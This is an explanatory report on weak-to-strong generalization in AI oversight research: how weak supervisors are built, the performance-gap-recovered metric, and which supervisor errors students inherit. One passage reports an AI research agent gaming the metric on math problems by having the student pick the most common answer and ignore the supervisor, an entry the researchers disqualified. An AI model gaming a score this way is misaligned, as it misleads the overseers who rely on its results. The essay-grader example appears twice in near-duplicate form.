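# Small models, corrupted labels and non-expert people as stand-ins for a weak supervisor

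## Why experimenters build a weak supervisor, and how they score the gap

In AI oversight research, a weak supervisor is a source of labels or judgements that is less accurate on a task than the model it teaches or checks could be. Experimenters build weak supervisors to study, with existing models, how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. They use tasks where someone can still grade the results.

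Developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a model that generates a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses nearly the same example and adds that models already write large amounts of code.

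People worry about tasks for which nobody has a reliable answer key, but an experimenter needs a key to tell whether a model learned the task or learned its supervisor's mistakes. So experimenters pick tasks with known answers (the ground truth), withhold those answers from the model in training, and make the supervisor worse than it needs to be.

Burns and colleagues admit that scoring against ground truth is a concession, since no one will have ground truth for work that people cannot evaluate. An experimenter who keeps checking a method against the answer key while adjusting it can also cheat by accident, by using information that a real supervisor would not have. Burns and colleagues did check many times, and as a partial guard they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks out of the development work. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment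 with openly available models, points out that even if a model does generalise well from poor labels, someone has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than those labels.

### The supervisor, the student and the ceiling

Every experiment of this kind compares three scores on the same test items. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues produce them as follows.

Experimenters take a dataset of questions with correct yes-or-no labels and split it in half, keeping questions that share a passage in the same half. They use the first half and its correct labels to fine-tune a small pretrained model, which means training a general-purpose language model further on this one task. The resulting model is the weak supervisor. It then labels the second half, and its predictions, including the mistakes, are the weak labels. Each weak label is a probability, such as 0.8 for "yes", rather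 than a plain yes or no.

The experimenters then train a larger pretrained model, the student, only on the weak labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on the correct labels and use that copy's accuracy as the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows" about the task, which is a slight overstatement. They measure the accuracy that one training recipe reaches with a given supply of correct labels, and a better recipe or more labels could change that accuracy.

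Training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, and a student that matched them perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's errors. The student might still do better than its supervisor, because a large pretrained model may already be capable of most of what the task requires. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task to do, and they can do that even if they are wrong fairly often. Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in nearly all of their language-model settings, by amounts that varied a good deal with the task.

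### Three ways to build the supervisor

The checkpoint supervisor is similar to the small-model supervisor just described, but it is a copy of a model saved earlier in its training. Both are cheap and fast because no people take part, and they work on any task with ground truth. The experimenter controls how weak the supervisor is, by choosing its size or amount of training, but not which items it gets wrong.

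Corrupted labels do not require a supervising model. The experimenter starts from ground truth and changes some labels by a rule, for instance by flipping them at random or flipping those of the longest questions. The experimenter can also flip just enough labels to match a particular small model's error rate. The corrupted labels and the small model's labels are then equally accurate, so any difference between the students trained on them comes from which labels are wrong.

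The third way to build a weak supervisor is to use people who lack expertise, time or access to the material. For example, they might see only a paper's abstract while the model reads the whole paper. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, without help from experts. Afterwards, experts score the result or experimenters check it against ground truth. The participants may write labels to train a student, or they may question the model and judge its answers directly. If they judge the answers directly, no student is trained, and the score is the accuracy of their judgements.

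### Performance gap recovered

Researchers usually report the outcome of a training experiment as the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The denominator is the capability gap, the difference between the supervisor's performance and what the student could achieve with correct labels. PGR is the share of that gap the student closes when it trains on the supervisor's weak labels instead. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1. The score is negative if the student ends up less accurate than the supervisor.

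An image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how the measure behaves. They ran it because a language model's pretraining text may have included questions and answers similar to those in their language tasks, which would make the model's abilities artificially easy to bring out. To avoid this problem, they used as students two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images alone, without class labels. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that is right on 56.6% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They froze each student network, fitted a single linear layer on top of it using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested it on another 10,000.

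| Student | Accuracy on AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | Capability gap (points) | Points gained over AlexNet | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 7.1 | 4.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 18.3 | 7.6 | 41.5% |

For the second student the sum is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 7.6 / 18.3, which is 41.5%. For the first it is 4.1 / 7.1. (The rounded accuracies give 57.7%; the published figure is 57.8%.)

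So the ViT-B/8 student is more accurate than ResNet-50 and gained more over the same supervisor, but has a lower PGR. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this reversal. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about half a percentage point, which shifts PGR by roughly 7 points for ResNet-50 and under 3 for ViT-B/8, while their PGRs differ by 16 points. The reversal comes from the students' different ceilings. ResNet-50 had only 7.1 points to gain and got more than half of them, whereas ViT-B/8 finished 10.7 points below its ceiling of 74.9%.

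Whether that makes ResNet-50 the better result depends on the purpose. The ViT is the better choice for classifying images. Someone studying how much of a model's ability weak labels can bring out has a reason to prefer PGR, but PGR depends on an accurate ceiling. If a poorer training recipe had put the ViT's ceiling at 70.0%, its PGR would have risen to 56.7% even though it classified no more images correctly.

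Experimenters can at least partly guard against this by treating the student and the ceiling model alike. When Burns and colleagues gave a student an extra round of training that also helps models trained on ground truth, they gave the ceiling model the same round before computing PGR. Had they kept the old ceiling, some of the measured recovery would have reflected only the general benefit of the extra training.

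PGR becomes less reliable as the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks. If the gap is two points, a chance change of one point in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left almost nothing to recover. If the supervisor beats the ceiling, the denominator is negative and the ratio is meaningless, so *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report behind Anthropic's post, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their two models partly to avoid these problems. They wanted a substantial gap and a supervisor that does better than guessing.

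PGR values from different studies may not be comparable, even when calculated correctly, because the studies may use different metrics. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC rather than accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. A student can improve its ranking of items without changing many of its yes-or-no answers, so its PGR could differ between the two metrics.

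PGR does not compare the student with the same model before it saw any weak labels. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors were less accurate than the same models with no fine-tuning. PGR also does not compare the student with a strong model trained on the few correct labels an experimenter may have. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a measure for this, the outperforming ratio, which does not require a ceiling. It divides the error of the strong model trained on the small correctly labelled set by the error of the student trained on weak labels. A ratio below 1 means that the experimenter would have done better to skip the weak supervisor and train the strong model on the correct labels.

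A more recent experiment raises a different doubt, about what a high PGR shows. Wen and colleagues set nine AI agents to search for training methods that raise PGR, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model as supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter model as student. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. But on mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student pick that answer and ignore the supervisor. The researchers disqualified this entry, which would otherwise have scored well because PGR depends only on the student's final accuracy, whether or not the weak labels contributed to it. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training set-up, the gain was half a point, which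 is within the noise. They suspect that the way they read out the model's preferences was at fault, so this single trial is weak evidence against the method, but it is still a reason not to assume that a PGR measured on one pair of models will hold for another.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

PGR describes the supervisor by a single number, its accuracy. Two supervisors can share that number and have very little else in common.

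Suppose two parents each write an answer sheet for a hundred multiplication problems, and each gets ten wrong. The first parent was tired and made mistakes at random. The second believes that seven times eight is 54, and ten of the problems involve seven times eight. A child who practises from the first sheet sees the correct product nearly every time, and any wrong answer conflicts with the other answers on the sheet. A child who practises from the second sheet learns that seven times eight is 54, because nothing on the sheet contradicts it.

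Both parents are wrong 10% of the time, so they have the same error rate. They differ in error structure, meaning which items a supervisor gets wrong and how predictable those mistakes are from the input. Anyone who has noticed the second parent's habit can predict which new problems that parent will get wrong, but nobody can do this for the first parent. Inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student reproduces after training. In this example, it differs between the two children even though their parents are equally accurate.

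Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a simplified student, a linear model scored by squared error. In the cleanest case they split the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. The student absorbs all of the first and filters out all of the second. Write E for the supervisor's squared error, E₁ for the part of it that the student can represent, and A for the squared error of the same student trained on ground truth, which plays the role of the ceiling. The student's squared error is then A + E₁, and putting these terms into the PGR formula gives

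$$\text{PGR} = 1 - \frac{E_1}{E - A}$$

The capability gap, E − A, depends on how wrong the supervisor is overall, but not on E₁. Two supervisors with the same gap to a student can therefore train it to quite different results. Li and Cai give a small example with two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. In one, the student's error is 3, a clear improvement on its supervisors. In the other, it is 6, and the student would have been better off not learning from them.

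The proof shows that equal accuracy cannot guarantee equal results, even in a very well-behaved setting, but it does not show how large the difference is in practice. As Li and Cai point out, it also does not cover fine-tuning a whole language model, because such a student does not respond linearly to its labels.

Burns and colleagues concede that the mistakes of today's small models may not resemble the mistakes people will make when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. This leaves two questions for anyone who substitutes one kind of weak supervisor for another. Do the errors from small models, corrupted labels and non-expert people fall on different items, and are some more predictable than others? And when two of these supervisors leave a student with the same capability gap, does the student face the same problem? Both answers depend on which mistakes the student learns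 from its labels.

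## Which of a supervisor's mistakes a student copies

For a task with yes-or-no answers, r(x) is the probability that the supervisor gives item x the wrong label. If a person labels the same item ten times and gets it wrong four times, r(x) is roughly 0.4. The supervisor's error rate is the average of r(x) over all items.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the student trains on a very large number of labels for items like x. A share 1 − r(x) of those labels will be "yes". If the student gives "yes" a probability p, its average log loss, the quantity that training usually minimises on such a task, is

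$$L(p) = -(1 - r(x))\log p - r(x)\log(1 - p)$$

This is lowest at p = 1 − r(x), so a student with unlimited data and capacity ends up matching how often the supervisor answers "yes". It then answers "yes" when p is above one half, that is, when r(x) is below one half. The same reasoning works for items whose correct answer is "no". Ignoring ties, the student is therefore wrong exactly where r(x) exceeds one half. In effect, it takes a majority vote of the supervisor's labels on each kind of item.

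Now compare supervisors that are all wrong 30% of the time, on a task where the ceiling is 100%.

| Where the supervisor errs | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.3 on every item | 70% | 100% | 1 |
| Always, on a fixed and recognisable 30% of items | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| With probability 0.6 on a fixed and recognisable half of the items | 70% | 50% | −0.67 |

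The top row is the tired parent with the multiplication sheet, and the vote removes all of that parent's mistakes. The middle row is the parent who believes that seven times eight is 54. In the bottom row, the student does worse than its supervisor because the vote turns a 60% chance of a mistake into a certain mistake. But the student errs only where r(x) is at least one half, so its error rate is at most twice the supervisor's.

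*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves similar bounds for learning in general. Fitting the noisy labels as well as possible adds error at most proportional to the noise. In the worst case, no other method avoids added error of that order without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. So a better training method cannot in general prevent this error for the student in the middle row, because nothing in its labels shows which ones are wrong.

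A student copies a supervisor's mistakes only if it can recognise the items the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose an experimenter permanently flips 30% of the labels by tossing a biased coin once per item. The student cannot tell from an item's content whether its label is wrong. A new item resembles many training items with correct labels and fewer with wrong ones, so the student behaves as if r(x) were 0.3 for every new item. Whether it copies a mistake depends on how often the supervisor errs across items that the student cannot tell apart.

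With more than two possible answers, the vote can stay correct despite far more mistakes, provided that the mistakes are spread over different wrong answers. If a supervisor is wrong with probability ε and its wrong answers fall evenly on s other classes, the correct class remains the most common answer as long as ε is below s/(s + 1). The limit is 50% when all the errors fall on one class and 90% when they are spread over nine. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) points out that this limit depends on how many classes the errors are spread over, not on how many the task has.

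PGR also depends on the metric used to compute it. Suppose half the items are truly "yes", and the supervisor mislabels 60% of those but only 10% of the "no" items. The student gives every true "yes" a 0.4 probability of being "yes" and every true "no" a 0.1 probability. It ranks the items perfectly, but it answers "no" to all of them because both probabilities are below 0.5. Its PGR is 1 by ROC AUC, the ranking measure that EleutherAI uses, and −0.43 by accuracy. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad range of label flips preserves the ranking, including flips that depend on the item as well as on its correct answer.

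### When the student cannot fit every mistake

A person may label the same question differently each time, but a small model always makes the same prediction, so r(x) is either 0 or 1. For this reason, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the usual theories of noisy labels do not fit weak supervision by a model. A student with unlimited data and capacity would copy all of the small model's mistakes, and PGR would be 0 on every task. Burns and colleagues found that students usually beat their supervisors, so a theory that explains their results cannot assume unlimited data and capacity.

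Lang and colleagues argue that a student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. If a student treats similar items alike, it can copy a mistake only by also giving the wrong answer on similar items that the supervisor labelled correctly, and training penalises those wrong answers.

They turn this into a bound. Take all the items with the same correct answer, and let α be the supervisor's error rate on them. Call two items neighbours if they are similar in some chosen sense, for instance if one is a paraphrase of the other. The bound uses a number c, which measures how well the correctly labelled items connect to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, then any sizeable group making up, say, half of the correctly labelled items has neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. (The condition need only hold for groups that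 some student of the given type could get right.) For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and that does not stray too far from the weak labels,

$$\text{student error} \le \text{disagreement with weak labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

When c is 0, the bound is no help, because any classifier's error is at most the supervisor's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. When c is above two thirds, the last term is negative, and a student that disagrees with few of the labels must be more accurate than its supervisor.

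Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The table covers the reviews that the rule labeled, and the last two columns give the worst of five training runs.

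| True sentiment | Measured c | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with the rule | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 35% |

The student removed most of the rule's error on negative reviews but did not reduce it overall on positive ones. With only two possible labels, each disagreement between the student and the rule either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the columns allow a rough estimate of how much error the student corrected and how much it added. The estimate is rough because the worst run for one column may not be the worst for the other. On positive reviews, the student corrected about 13 or 14 of the rule's 33 points of error and added about 15 or 16 of its own, so more than two fifths of its final error was new. On negative reviews, it corrected about 9 or 10 of the rule's 11 points and added 2 or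 3. Accuracy alone does not separate copied errors from new ones, which is a reason to measure inherited error item by item.

The same rule could train a much worse student. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then fit the labels perfectly and copy every mistake. So whether a student copies a mistake depends partly on how easily it can represent the supervisor's rule. But Lang and colleagues' evidence is thin. It comes from one task, and they could only estimate c with a heuristic search because finding the worst-connected group exactly is intractable.

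*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) raises a more basic objection. On Lang and colleagues' account, students correct mistakes only by failing to fit them, but large networks often fit wrong training labels and still answer new items correctly. Xue and colleagues look instead at a model's principal representations, roughly the main directions along which its internal features vary across the data. In their theory, the student does not repeat errors that fall outside its own principal representations, even if it has memorised the mislabelled training items. The damaging errors occur where the student's principal representations contain something that the weak model's lack, so the student misses what it could have learned from correct labels.

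Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyse an extreme case in a mathematical model. The weak labels are barely better than guessing, and the student fits all of them exactly. The student could also represent the weak model perfectly, which they require partly to exclude the easier case of labels flipped independently at random. Yet under certain conditions, the student goes from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on new items as the number of weak labels grows, because its features emphasise the correct pattern more strongly than the supervisor's do.

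More labels do not always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which teacher and student can learn the same functions and train by the same rule. The student beats the teacher only if the number of weak labels falls in a middle range. With too few labels it has too little signal, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. This is consistent with Wu and Sahai, whose student always has more features than training examples and so never approaches the unlimited data that the majority-vote argument assumes. A student with the same features as its supervisor does approach that limit, and ends up copying the supervisor.

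### Misfit and gain

There is a cleaner result for tasks where the answer is a number. Suppose two graders score handwritten essays. Half the essays are long and half are short, and, independently, half are neat and half are messy. The *handwriting grader* gives neat essays 2 points too many and messy essays 2 too few, and also gives long essays 1 point too many and short essays 1 too few. The *length grader* has the same biases, but of 2 points for length and 1 for handwriting.

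Suppose two graders score handwritten essays. Handwriting shifts the first grader's scores up or down by 2 points and length shifts them by 1, while the second grader's biases are the other way round. Each grader is off by +3, +1, −1 and −3 on a quarter of the essays each, so both have a mean squared error of 5. A student model then trains on typed copies of the essays, with one grader's scores as labels. The copies show length but not handwriting, so over many essays the handwriting bias averages out and the student learns only the length bias. If the true scores depend only on the typed text, the student's mean squared error is 1 when it learns from the first grader and 4 when it learns from the second.

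The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and its training labels. Here it comes entirely from the handwriting bias that the student could not learn, and it is 4 for the handwriting grader and 1 for the length grader. In both cases the misfit equals the student's improvement over its grader.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this:

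$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}$$

All three quantities are mean squared differences. In the proof, each possible way of scoring the items is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their scores. The functions that the student can learn form a region, which must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two learnable functions is also learnable. This holds when experimenters train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network. The proof also assumes that the truth lies in the region. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. From there, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least a right angle apart, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. By Pythagoras, the squared distance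 from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges to the inequality.

Charikar and colleagues checked the relation on synthetic data and on three datasets of molecular properties such as solubility, and report that the gain closely tracked the misfit. They also suggest choosing the student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this method picked the best of eight students. But the true error was higher than this difference for all eight (1.07 against 0.90 for the best), so the clean inequality did not hold there. A second theorem allows for this by adding terms for a limited sample and for a student that cannot quite represent the truth.

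That last condition matters because a student can depart from its labels either because it is correcting them or because it can't follow them, and the misfit alone doesn't show which. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network with better features supervised the one with worse features, the misfit matched the *loss* in accuracy. They got the same reversal without swapping when they pretrained both networks on much less data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

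### Inherited and filtered error

In the essay example, the student inherits the bias about length and filters out the bias about handwriting, which is the split Li and Cai prove for linear students. If the true scores also depended on handwriting, so much that a student trained on correct scores would have a squared error of 2, the two students' errors would be 3 and 6, as in Li and Cai's small example.

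*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a softer version of the same split in high-dimensional linear regression. The student copies the teacher's error in the directions that it has learned, and strongly dampens but does not remove the error in the directions that it has not. If the teacher lacks a feature entirely, the student also has to discard information it could have used, in order to match the teacher's labels. This loss would not be visible in a list of wrong labels.

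A full table of the two graders' error correlations is not enough to tell which one is the better teacher. The table has a 5 for each grader and a 4 for the pair, which is the product of their errors on each essay, averaged over the essays. Swapping the graders leaves the table unchanged, even though one grader's student will have an error of 1 and the other's will have an error of 4.

Li and Cai prove that this is true in general. Even if the squared error of every supervisor, the correlation between every pair and the weights used to combine them are all fixed, the student's error can lie anywhere from the ceiling model's error to that error plus the combined supervisor's squared error. This holds as long as there is room for errors of both kinds. For example, if a single supervisor has a squared error of 5 and the ceiling model has an error of 2, the student's error can be anywhere from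 2 to 7. The theorem concerns squared error, but there is reason for similar caution about error consistency, because it also compares labellers with each other and leaves out the student.

The least accurate supervisor can therefore be the best teacher. Suppose a new grader joins the other two and is off by 5 points for handwriting but only 0.1 for length. This grader's squared error is 25.01, five times that of the others, yet a student trained on the grader's scores would have a squared error of 0.01. If graders were weighted by accuracy, this one would get almost no weight. Li and Cai show that when weights are chosen to make the combined labels accurate, the gap between the student's error and the ceiling model's can be any number of times larger than it would be with the best weights. They also simulated supervisors and ranked them by their own accuracy and by their value to the student.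 The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai constructed these errors, so the simulation doesn't show how often real supervisors behave like this.

Without an answer key, an experimenter cannot in general work out which errors a student has inherited. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart with any amount of unlabelled data. In both, the student of one particular supervisor has a misfit of 1, but its squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. The situations differ only in the truth, which in both cases lies partly outside what the student can represent. This is consistent with the work of Charikar and colleagues, who assume that the student can represent the truth, or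 nearly so. An experimenter who relies on misfit is relying on the same assumption.

However, a few correct labels help a lot. The number Li and Cai need to choose weights for several supervisors grows with the number of supervisors, not the size of the student. With ten supervisors, they have at most nine unknown quantities to estimate, however many features the student has.

### Students that are not linear

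In Li and Cai's results, "linear" describes how the student responds to its labels. Training on the average of two sets of labels must produce the average of the students that each set would produce separately. This is true of a linear layer fitted by least squares on a frozen network, and of some methods that limit how closely the layer fits its labels. It stops being true if the experimenter adjusts the training settings separately for each set of labels, which is common practice. It is true of fine-tuning a whole network only where a linear approximation works well. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic.

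Even among linear students, error divides into inherited and filtered parts only when the student fits its labels as closely as its features allow. Many training methods instead pull predictions towards zero to avoid overfitting. For example, if a student learns exactly half of any value it trains on and the true value is 1, training on the truth makes it predict 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If its supervisor's answer is 2, the student predicts 1 and has no error, because the supervisor's mistake cancels the student's own bias. PGR is then 1.33, which means the student has exceeded the ceiling set by training on the truth.

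How much of this holds under full fine-tuning is an empirical question. When training changes the student's features, the student may come to represent an error it would have filtered out at the start, so the boundary between the two kinds of error could shift with the labels. The most relevant evidence comes from Xue and colleagues, who used a linear analysis to derive a measure of overlap between the weak and strong models' representations. They tested it in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models, including cases where they fine-tuned the entire model. The measure correlated strongly with student performance and did not require ground truth to compute. This supports the broad idea that a student's representations determine which mistakes it picks up, but a correlation across many pairs of models does not identify which of its supervisor's mistakes a particular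 student will repeat.

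## Smaller models and earlier checkpoints as supervisors

The clearest results on inherited error apply to linear students, but most experimenters fine-tune the whole student. Burns and colleagues did this in the original small-model experiments, using supervisors and students from the GPT-4 family. These models shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, but their pretraining compute varied over seven orders of magnitude. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants.

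Burns and colleagues applied the procedure described earlier in three settings.

The language setting used 22 public datasets on reading comprehension, science, sentiment, ethical judgement and similar subjects. Each multiple-choice question was converted into yes-or-no items, each asking whether one possible answer was right. The labels were balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

In the chess setting, a model reads the moves that led to a position and writes the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 solved puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student.

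In reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person prefers. The ground truth is people's recorded choices, so even the ceiling model learns only to agree with human labellers, who are sometimes careless or inconsistent.

| Setting | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
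| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

Burns and colleagues do not know why the settings differ so much, and no single remedy worked in all three. On chess, where wide gaps between supervisor and student were the problem, they added two intermediate models. The small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. The same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people preferred, raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points.

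### A loss that lets the student disagree

On language tasks, the most successful change was to the training target. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards the weak label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{weak label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1}$$

The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The student therefore first learns what the task is from the labels, then relies more on its own predictions. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 for an item, but a large student leans towards "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.775, so training pushes the student further towards "yes" despite the label.

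The confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. This is roughly as expected, since the loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, and a small student's predictions are less often right.

The method also uses a little information that a real supervisor might not have. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which suits the datasets they had balanced. They report that this made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets but a significant difference for a few.

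### What students copy from a small model

Burns and colleagues found that a student can overfit by getting better at predicting the labels its supervisor would give to new items, including the wrong ones. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising.

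They estimated how much overfitting to the weak labels hurt each student by stopping training when the student did best on ground truth. They call this cheating, because a real experimenter would not know when to stop. On language tasks it raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. On reward modelling it gained about 5 points over training to the end. The confidence loss reduced the problem. On language tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, stopping by ground truth gained about 15 points over stopping by weak labels with plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

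*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes one way long training could cause this sort of damage. In its mathematical model, the student has learned a hard feature in pretraining that the teacher cannot learn, while the teacher has learned an easier feature specific to the task. The student can learn the easy feature from the teacher's imperfect labels and keep the hard one. But if it trains on the labels for too long, it can forget the hard feature, which they don't reinforce.

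On a yes-or-no task, three numbers are enough to work out what share of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy and g the share of items on which they agree. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so those items cancel out of g − s. Where it is wrong, agreeing means being wrong. If the student repeats a share b of the mistakes, then g − s = (1 − w)(2b − 1), and so

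$$b = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g - s}{2(1 - w)}$$

In an invented example, a supervisor has 70% accuracy, its student has 76%, and they agree on 80% of the items. The student repeats 17 of the supervisor's 30 percentage points of error, so b is about 0.57. It corrects the other 13 and adds 7 of its own. The 6-point gain in accuracy reflects only the difference between the errors corrected and the errors added.

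Burns and colleagues report that, with plain fine-tuning, the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the settings where the confidence loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. By the formula, those students repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' mistakes.

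Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger student has more capacity to fit its labels, including the wrong ones. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited. But at least part of the trend has a simpler explanation. On a yes-or-no task, a student repeats a supervisor's mistake whenever it gets the same item wrong, and a larger model would probably get more of those items right whatever it trained on. Comparing the student with the ceiling model on the items the supervisor got wrong could help separate copied mistakes from mistakes on items that are hard for both supervisor and student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests whether similarity between supervisor and student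 before training predicts the gain.

Some of the inherited error seems to lie near the student's output, where a few correct labels might remove it. Burns and colleagues froze students that had trained on weak labels and fitted a linear classifier to their final internal features using ground truth. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 72% for the same classifier on the original pretrained models and 82% for full fine-tuning on ground truth. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's features, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's.

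A small model's confidence also helps identify which of its labels are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated, so labels with a stated probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Yet keeping only the most confident labels rarely helped. It improved results when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. One likely reason is that confident labels tend to belong to easy items. In a separate test with correct labels, training on easy items alone generally gave lower accuracy than including harder ones, so a filter that removes wrong labels may also remove the most useful items.

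### Newer models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The models come from different developers, so they differed in pretraining data as well as size. PGR was above 0 on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

The confidence loss did less well there. It beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but tests that also account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so its losses must have tended to be larger than its wins. EleutherAI points out that its models correspond to a part of the original range where the confidence loss had little effect. The result therefore does not contradict the jump to nearly 80%, but the jump remains untested at that scale. EleutherAI also tried having the trained student relabel its own data and training a fresh copy on the new labels, and tried removing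 the labels that disagreed most with the student's internal features. Neither method consistently improved the results.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used Qwen-14B as the student and compared two supervisors, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (everyday reasoning about a short text).

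| Supervisor | Task | Capability gap (points) | PGR, plain | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 28.7 | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 25.0 | 4% | −11% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 22.6 | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 9.6 | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 11.0 | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 10.6 | 21% | 21% |

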